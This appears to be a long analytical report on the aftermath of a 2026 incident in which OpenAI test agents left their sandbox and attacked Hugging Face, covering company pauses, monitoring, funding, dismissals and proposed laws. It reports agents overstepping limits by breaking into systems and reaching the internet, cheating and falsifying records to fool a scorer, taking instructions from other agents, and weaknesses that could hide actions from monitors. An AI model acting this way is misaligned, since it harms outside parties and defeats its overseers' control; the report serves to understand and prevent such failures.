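Agreed by OpenAI and outside investigators or reporters:

1. Many of the tasks were impossible or nearly so, and the agents rarely gave up.
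2. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow.
3. A shared internal service let supposedly isolated agents exchange messages and reach the internet.
4. Agents adopted goals and followed instructions that came from other agents.
5. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, and without monitoring the agents' chains of thought.
6. Staff saw signs of trouble in May, June and July, but the tests continued or soon resumed.

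Likely, but based only on OpenAI's own analysis:

7. Training rewarded models for cheating and for probing the systems around them.
8. Training models to work together led them to do so when OpenAI had not allowed it.

Disputed or unexplained:

9. The sandbox may have been badly designed. Keirstead thinks the agents had access they did not need, while OpenAI emphasises the unknown flaws.
10. Knowledge of the message board did not reach the leaders of the security response, for reasons that OpenAI was still reviewing in August.
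11. OpenAI may have disregarded an earlier warning about its training methods, as the Financial Times report implies.

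## Has the incident brought money and people to alignment research?

OpenAI has put more staff and computing power into safety since July 2026, but much of that has gone into security and monitoring, which contain models without making them better behaved. Outside the company, the largest sums either predate the incident or have no clear connection to it. OpenAI has also lost several safety staff.

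### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This was a sensible stage to stop, because OpenAI thinks this reward-based training taught the July agents to cheat. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller ones and looked for stronger evidence that its models behaved as intended.

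Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls the pause the first time OpenAI had stopped any AI development over safety. The incident was only one of the reasons. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Forlini reports that OpenAI had already committed in the framework to pausing development at that level. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". So some kind of pause was probably due in August even if no agent had left its sandbox.

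Some evidence suggests that the incident mattered by itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had told a security conference earlier that week, before the announcement about Astra, that the company was slowing its tests while it improved security. However, OpenAI may already have had early results on the model. The order of events is hard to reconstruct because, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company did not answer a reporter who asked when the slowdown had begun.

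The pause did little to delay OpenAI's next product, Astra, which the company released on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in August that the pause would affect later releases, according to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026).

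In September another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters does not make clear whether this included the large run on hold since August, which had not restarted by 26 August. The September escape was much less serious than July's, but it shows that the first repairs were incomplete.

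Some online commenters quoted by Yicai doubted the pause altogether. They pointed out that outsiders could not check OpenAI's security work, and wondered whether AI companies might start using safety to explain away training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time. Its revenue had grown by 18% between the first and second quarters, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed. This pressure gave the company a reason to avoid delays, but also to present any delay it already had as caution.

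Outsiders can check at least one result of the later work. Before resuming in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that attackers could have used to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions and a public record of the flaw. This shows that OpenAI did serious security testing in the autumn, but not what it did during the two weeks in August.

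### Research or operations?

OpenAI's measures match the agreed causes of the incident fairly closely. Some are meant to change how models behave, which is the purpose of alignment research. Others contain or monitor the models, or set rules for staff, and are better described as operations.

| Cause | OpenAI's response | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks | Rewards for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely | Alignment |
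| Agents adopted goals from other agents | Exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions | Alignment |
| Some agents reasoned for very long periods | Exercises that teach models to keep to their task and permissions during long work | Alignment |
| Training probably rewarded cheating | Better detection of unsafe behaviour in scoring, at more stages of training | Alignment |
| A shared service let agents communicate and reach the internet | Stronger sandboxes, fewer shared services and less internet access | Operations |
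| OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning | Monitoring of all training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Operations |
| Staff saw warnings, but the tests continued | Clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop or restart a run | Operations |

The division is rough, because teaching one company's next model to stop safely is both product development and alignment work. It contributes to research in the fuller sense if OpenAI learns which methods work and why, and publishes enough for others to use them. OpenAI promised in August to share substantially more about its alignment research.

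Monitoring is the only measure for which OpenAI has given a running cost. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the staff who receive a top-priority alert can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. If the system works as planned, staff would stop a dangerous run within about an hour of its detection, whereas the July agents attacked Hugging Face for more than two days.

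OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the models it covers. Its share of the company's total computing is smaller, because only some of that total goes to monitored models. For example, if a company uses 200 units of computing and 50 go to models that need monitoring, monitoring adds about 10 units, or 5% of the total. Like patient monitoring in a drug trial, this monitoring grows with the amount of activity, so an increase next year might only mean that the company was running more agents.

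The method also depends partly on a model's chain of thought reflecting its real aims. Forlini notes that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have shown that it doesn't always. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions there. How well that training works is a question for alignment research, and OpenAI now depends much more on it working than it did before July.

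OpenAI has also promised to devote more computing to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It moved some staff to security, safety and alignment, but did not disclose in its August announcements how many moved or how many of them went to alignment.

A less noticed decision by OpenAI may have helped alignment researchers more directly. Much of the research on Astra could not restart until the company had moved it to more secure systems, and it moved safety and alignment work first. For some weeks, OpenAI was probably doing less research in total, with alignment making up a larger share of it. OpenAI has published neither the total nor the share, so it is unclear whether the amount of alignment research rose or fell.

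OpenAI has continued to test its defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, lists three kinds of weakness that the company's agents found when staff told them to break out. The agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. These tests deliberately reproduced part of the July failure. In November OpenAI announced a further round of security testing with an outside firm, Cathedral. This work is useful, but it mostly concerns the strength of the sandbox and does little to explain why a model would try to leave it.

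Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that reviewed the July incident, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate pilot review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had corrected every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI's wider review of its agents' past activity might be more valuable for research than any of these repairs. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Researchers who study failures usually lack a collection that large, with lesser cases as well as famous ones. But outsiders would need detailed descriptions of the cases to learn much from it.

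### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Unlike OpenAI's, the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed later all involved models that already had internet access, whether by design or by mistake, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). A stronger sandbox would not have helped where staff had left the connection open. Those companies needed to check what each test allowed a model to reach, and to train models to respect limits even when nothing enforced them.

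Anthropic had been cautious in public before July. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, and called for a global pause in AI development, Axios reports. The incident therefore can't explain all of its later warnings. It is less clear how much Anthropic or Google DeepMind changed their testing because of what happened at OpenAI.

### Money from outside

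Coefficient Giving announced its $160 million grant to Resolution on 6 July, five days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems and 15 days before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The grant can't have been a response. The same funder had already been supporting Redwood Research. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood, a nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant. Earlier funding had created one of the two groups that could investigate when OpenAI needed help. The nuclear utilities had no such group in 1979 and had to found INPO after their accident.

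In August, the AI company Thinking Machines began offering safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for training models. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) links the offer to the company's recent release of models that anyone can download and modify. The suggested topics include reward hacking and ways that models might deceive their monitors, both of which came up in July, as well as measuring the most harm that a downloadable model could do, which did not come up then. The credits may be very useful to a student or a small group, but the grant to Resolution was 3,200 times the maximum offered to each researcher.

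The British government's allocations of 24 October are much larger. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, they include £120 million for the AI Security Institute, for testing, research and technical standards. That is about $160 million, the same size as the grant to Resolution. The institute also had its own reasons to worry, having reported in early August that the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its routine tests. The Hugging Face incident could easily have strengthened the institute's case for money, but EconoTimes doesn't mention it and describes the plan as protecting infrastructure, public services and businesses from AI-related threats.

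Most of the £415 million is for safety work other than alignment, with £130 million for cybersecurity and £165 million for protection against biological threats. Part of the institute's £120 million may go to alignment research. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £100 million each to a new biosecurity laboratory, mainly in credits and access to their models, and Google DeepMind will collaborate with it.

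A few months may also be too short to judge. Foundations and governments often take months to approve a grant, and gene therapy trials did not decline sharply until two or three years after Gelsinger died. A rise in alignment funding caused by the July incident might not appear until 2027.

### Does safety funding now depend on AI shares?

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Stan starts from an interview in which Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, predicted that new wealth from AI would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he said was four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Berger assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public, which makes it easier for founders and employees to turn their holdings into donations.

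Anthropic listed on 19 November. The Associated Press reported that it was the largest share offering on record and that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. The listing makes Berger's prediction more plausible, but little of the money could have reached researchers by early December, because founders and employees usually cannot sell their shares for some months after a listing.

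Such funding would also be uncertain, because its value would depend on the share price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. According to Fortune, they fell below that price within a week and stood about 45% above it on 4 December. A promise of a million shares to a safety organisation would have been worth $83 million at the offer price and about $120 million two weeks later. An organisation would find it hard to hire researchers for several years on a promise whose value changed that much.

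Stan's argument is strongest as a warning about future growth. The grants to Resolution and Redwood came before Anthropic's listing, so the field could raise large sums without it. The $40 billion is a forecast for all American philanthropy, and most of it may go to health, education or other causes. If only 1% went to alignment research, that would still be $400 million a year, or two and a half times the grant to Resolution. However, a failure at an AI company could reduce the value of the shares that pay for research into such failures. University gene therapy researchers had some protection from this problem because the NIH did not fund their work with biotechnology shares.

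### People who left and people who were dismissed

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) gives the company's reply that the team still existed and that its research leaders all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. In both accounts, different people now lead work on different dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team.

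The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* calls this the third safety group OpenAI has broken up, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. OpenAI denies the third case, which makes it doubtful. The company had recently lost Johannes Heidecke, its previous head of safety, and Chloé Bakalar, its ethics lead. Engadget doesn't give their reasons for leaving, and the restructuring was part of OpenAI's preparations for its stock market listing, so there is no good evidence that the incident caused either departure.

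In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor, and believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

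Outsiders can't judge which account is right, because OpenAI has not said what information was involved. The researchers told OpenAI's oversight bodies that they feared the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly about safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who see a colleague lose a job after dealing with outside investigators may tell the next ones less, unless the company explains what they may share. Since METR and Redwood relied on OpenAI's cooperation for nearly everything they learned about July, this reluctance could harm safety research more than OpenAI's loss of three researchers, who may well continue their work elsewhere, as many of Uber's engineers did at Aurora.

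The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* is better evidence of concern among staff across the industry. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The timing suggests the incident encouraged some people to sign. But Anthropic had called for a pause in June, so the idea was already familiar, and the organisers may have begun work before the disclosure.

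OpenAI's leaders soon used similar language. In August the company described its own pause as "pacing model development", and Pachocki said it was important to start building tools for coordinating such decisions between companies and countries. ABC News reports that Altman promised to "act unilaterally in the meantime". None of this shows that anyone moved into alignment research, since an engineer can sign a letter without changing what they work on.

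Finding out whether researchers moved would require counting the people working on alignment at each company before and after July. Job advertisements and applications to training programmes could be an early sign of whether newcomers are choosing the field. Departures alone are a poor guide because the press covers them but not ordinary hiring.

### Have researchers turned to quicker results?

OpenAI's new alignment work includes exercises on impossible tasks, other agents' instructions and long assignments, which closely match the events of July. But the company had started on some of these problems earlier. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before its disclosure, describes a model built for long tasks that had failed in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI had paused employees' access to the model, developed new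 tests and begun monitoring whole sequences of actions. It linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on the day the article appeared, so this work can't have been a response to the attack. The incident probably gave these problems more urgency and resources.

Focusing on the last failure can make safety tests misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra's safety tests, including a "honeypot", which gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to explain which tests it had built after training, and how the honeypot related to both the training and the July incident. These details matter because a model trained on situations like those of July and then tested on similar ones may pass without having become safer in general. De Havilland made a comparable mistake when it tested the Comet for fatigue on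 a cabin that earlier tests had strengthened. OpenAI acknowledges in the revision that finding no failures in these tests does not establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it, has made the clearest move towards quicker work. On 3 December, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would focus less on explaining neural networks completely and more on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while methods for translating a model's internal activity into text were improving. Anthropic already uses such methods in some of its monitors, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

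Those reasons would apply even if no agent had ever attacked Hugging Face. The growing abilities of AI models could also explain the team's deadline, since the results of ten-year research may come too late to help. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence that the incident changed the team's priorities. Quick research also isn't necessarily worse. Investigators at Farnborough found the fatigue in the Comet's cabin in only a few months, and the engineers who improved CT scanners mostly developed existing methods.

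Researchers will also need time to work out why training that rewarded cheating and teamwork produced a large group of agents willing to break into another company. The most direct way to find out would be to experiment on the research model that led the attack, but OpenAI has quarantined that model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This is a reasonable precaution with a model that broke into several companies' systems, but it means researchers will have to study the failure in records or try to recreate it in other models.

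## Do the government responses fit the failure?

Governments have mostly responded to the July incident with measures they were already preparing. A US House bill on licensed auditors fits the failure best, because it covers internal deployment, which means running a model inside the company that built it, including in tests. That bill is still in committee, and the American measures closest to taking effect are voluntary. Hardly any of the responses would pay for alignment research.

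### What was already moving

The Trump administration took office wanting few rules for AI. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) traces the administration's change of direction to April 2026, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. Mythos's hacking abilities alarmed national security officials and made financial regulators fear attacks on banks. In early June the president issued Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to strengthen their networks and set up a classified process for testing how well the most capable models can hack. Companies could choose to give the government access 30 days before releasing a model. The order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

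The government soon did something close to licensing anyway. Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including its own employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, which became widely available on 9 July.

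All of these steps concerned models that companies were selling or about to sell. They would not have covered the research model that led the July attack, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. Senator Mark Warner's proposal had the same gap, since he had suggested before OpenAI's disclosure that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes Warner afterwards calling the incident "precisely why" such testing was needed.

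Members of the House were also working on AI legislation before July. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on AI incident reporting on 25 June. The published draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Moran sponsors with the California Democrat Ted Lieu, is timestamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part in it. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July and cited the incident as a reason for it. Birkland found the same pattern after other disasters. The early drafting also helps explain why the bill fits the incident so badly.

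### Why state laws did not compel disclosure

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm. The thresholds range from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The agents injured nobody, and rebuilding some of Hugging Face's servers cost far less than $1 billion.

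The remaining category requires no injury, but an incident has to meet three conditions at once:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. It demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena think a lawyer could argue the first condition either way. The second is arguably met, since OpenAI was testing the models' hacking and did not intend them to attack a real company. The third is the hardest to meet, because a break-in with limited damage is far from mass injury. The falsified records that Wijk and colleagues later found slightly strengthen the case for deception, although the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. A company that wanted to stay silent would still have had a respectable legal argument.

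Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien also conclude in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably fell below the state thresholds, and that even a mandatory report would have contained little more than a summary.

The basic defect is that a company doesn't have to report an incident until it knows whether an agent meant to deceive anyone, or whether its behaviour points to a larger danger. That usually becomes clear only after an investigation. Arnold and Llerena would make companies report anything likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure, including in models the public can't use. To limit the burden, they would let companies combine and anonymise reports, and allow more time when an incident is not urgent.

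OpenAI disclosed the attack after Hugging Face had already made it public. Companies feel much less pressure when a failure stays inside their own systems, as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research points out in *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The agents' message board was this kind of failure for about two months. If the agents had never reached Hugging Face, outsiders might not have heard of it.

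### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill covers AI systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down. The companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days.

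After an incident, the department could order a company to slow or shut down the system, but it would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. A violation could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and ignoring an emergency order could cost up to ten times as much.

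Under the bill, a covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so the bill probably would not apply to a repeat of the July incident. Tom's Hardware and TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) both make this point. One could argue that the bill would apply, because it defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the test was still running, and the bill does not define "other structured testing".

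The revenue rule creates a second gap. OpenAI never sold the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale in July 2026, so it earned little or nothing in 2025. If the rule applies to each model separately, neither model would have qualified. Homeland Security could correct this by updating its definitions of covered companies and systems, but the bill gives it no similar power over the exclusion for testing.

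Even without these gaps, the bill would not have solved OpenAI's main problem. The company could already stop its agents, and briefly did in early July, but it restarted them because the people in charge did not understand what had gone wrong. The reporting deadline would not have helped either, because OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced it the next day, two weeks sooner than the bill would have required.

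### The bill on licensed auditors

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closer. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, with two more sponsors from each party. It developed from a broader draft they had published in June. The duties increase with a company's size:

| Company | Threshold | Main duties |
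|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
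| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures at least every six months |

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control" of a model, with no minimum harm and no exception for tests. This could have alerted the Commerce Department before the agents entered Hugging Face. If the activity that OpenAI's staff found on 27 June counted as loss of control, the company would have had to report it by 30 June, 11 days before the attack. If the duty began only with the break-in that staff discovered on 5 July, the deadline would have been 8 July, three days before the attack.

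But the bill's list of definitions doesn't include loss of control. OpenAI's lawyers might have decided that neither event qualified, in which case the first report would have been due on 23 July, after the public knew. A clear definition would therefore do more to speed up reporting than a shorter deadline would.

The verifiers would have much better access than METR and Redwood Research had. A company would have to give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the verifiers would have to report any important limits. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment after an incident. Such an assessment could have covered the early signs in May and OpenAI's training methods, both of which OpenAI excluded from the July review.

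Companies would still choose and pay their own verifiers, which gives a verifier a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and a verifier could lose its licence if a company it had approved turned out to have inadequate protections. But the bill also shields verifiers, even careless ones, from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes.

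The computing threshold may also become a problem because officials could raise it but not lower it, while developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The system would also start slowly. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its rules, and the largest companies would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If Congress passed the bill this month, those companies might not have to hire one until mid-2028.

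Both bills were in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends. In January he joins the leadership of the new Democratic House majority, which should make some kind of law more likely.

The main dispute is whether states may set stronger rules than the federal government. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar them from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. On 19 November Trahan published a summary under which stronger state laws would stand, but no revised text has followed. Lieu says he would reject a federal law that prevented states from going further. The July incident exposed gaps in previously untested state laws. If the federal definition also proved too narrow, a ban on stronger state laws would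 leave only Congress able to correct it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company is now supposed to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, and hire an outside auditor to do the same, by 31 December. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). But *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. *Super Intelligence,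 Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House has considered making the accord binding.

The timing is awkward, because companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum standards. They will also be choosing their own checkers, much as sponsors of gene therapy trials chose their own monitors under the rules of 2000. The accord could still be useful if the January standards cover research models and test environments. An auditor who looked only at products would have missed what happened at OpenAI between May and July.

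A federal task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it commissioned a report on the risks AI poses to cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models themselves. It also put Emil Michael, an administration official, in charge of setting up a system for reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told companies a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The 120 days would end in mid-February if counted from that meeting.

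This reporting system may matter more than the audits, because it could collect the near misses that state laws do not cover. But officials would need people who could study the reports, and researchers outside government would need to see at least a summary. NIH received hundreds of overdue reports after Gelsinger's death, and most contained little information about the danger that had killed him.

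### Europe and Britain

The European Union already has strong powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The Next Web put the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a global turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

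By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported, citing Euronews. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly this month. Some lawyers argue that the European law doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research, which would leave it with much the same gap as the American laws. If they are wrong, the Commission could obtain evidence about training and missed warnings that OpenAI kept out of the outside review. The United States could benefit too, because the Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries by agreement, as Arnold and Llerena note.

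Britain has started with diplomacy. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that countries agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. According to Business Quarter, Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September.

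A compact could encourage companies in different countries to report the same kinds of incident. But many governments could sign a promise to keep humans in control without changing how any company runs its tests. OpenAI's staff were formally in control throughout July, and some of them had seen the warnings.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

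Two of these ideas fit the July failure well. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have recognised the message board's importance in May, and power over training is the only idea that could directly affect how models learn to cheat. The waiting period is less relevant to the July failure, because the agents were taking a hacking test, not building a successor.

Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. According to Kahn and Forlini, he had earlier argued that the leading companies want complicated safety rules that only they could follow, which would keep out newer competitors.

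The worry is reasonable, since large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones. But lawmakers can limit the problem by exempting small companies, and the FRONTIER Act applies its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. The waiting period might hurt Anthropic, because it would delay whichever company had the strongest model while others caught up. Anthropic's interest in a rule is a reason to examine the details, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

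### Money in the elections

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates in this election cycle by mid-October. Some of the donors were AI researchers, including one at Redwood Research. Leading the Future, a political fund set up to discourage regulation, started with more than $100 million from technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It had spent only $28.4 million and reported no new donations for the third quarter. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested.

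The totals aren't directly comparable, because the $48 million covers many groups and donors while the $28.4 million covers one fund and its affiliates. Both exclude the last weeks of the campaign. Hashim and Irwin attribute the fund's trouble partly to public reaction to the summer's rogue AI incidents, but also to the fund's clumsy tactics. Safety groups had also been well funded for years. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 supporting Moran, a sponsor of the Kill Switch Act.

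Campaign money may help pass a law, but it does not fund research. The $48 million is 30% of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution. Leading the Future also fairly points out that any law will need 60 votes in the Senate, so winning House races will not be enough.

### Was the machine too powerful, or was the door open?

The legal scholar Kate Klonick thinks Washington has drawn the wrong lesson. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* (2026), she argues that OpenAI described its own control failure in a way that advertised its product. If the public hears that the models were too clever to contain, the company looks impressive, and lawmakers naturally turn to a kill switch to stop an over-powerful machine.

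According to Klonick, the incident instead revealed that a company had disabled its safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed another business to harm, with no outside oversight and no clear liability. Klonick favors duller remedies, such as compulsory incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to third parties. None requires lawmakers to believe AI is about to escape human control. Klonick also warns that a poor rule is hard to remove, as website cookie notices show, and that export controls can already serve as a kill switch.

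This is a strong criticism of the Kill Switch Act. Klonick also says, correctly, that most existing and proposed rules don't cover internal deployment, though the FRONTIER Act does.

Two days earlier, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS had made the best case for the opposite view. They argue that the main lesson is misalignment, because nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. They cite METR's finding that at least one in six successes by frontier models on its hardest tasks involved cheating. The UK AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested either cheated or tried to. If models commonly behave this way, a better sandbox protects people only until a more capable model finds a way out. Aligning models with human intentions is an unsolved scientific problem, and companies racing one another may spend too little on it.

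Later evidence partly supports each side. OpenAI's repeat of the test showed that its normal restraints could make break-ins far rarer, so ordinary precautions would have prevented many of them. But in October its agents escaped from hardened virtual machines when staff told them to try, so it would be unwise to rely on a barrier just because nobody has broken through it yet.

Klonick and CNAS differ more in their accounts of the failure than in the laws they propose. Both want compulsory incident reports and rules or checks on what companies do internally. CNAS also wants the government to advance alignment research, which is not on Klonick's list. Klonick's remedies would reduce the harm a badly behaved model can do, but they would not explain why it behaves that way.

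### What the measures would reach

| Measure | Causes it could address | Does it reach internal deployment? | Effect on alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| State reporting laws | Few, since most reports follow serious harm | In part | Leave it alone |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Failure to stop a dangerous run | Mostly not, because it excludes testing | Leave it alone, though preserved evidence could help |
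| FRONTIER Act | Weak sandboxes, missing monitoring, missed warnings | Yes | Create paid work in auditing, possibly slow some research |
| White House accord | The same, if the January standards require it | Undecided | Leave it alone |
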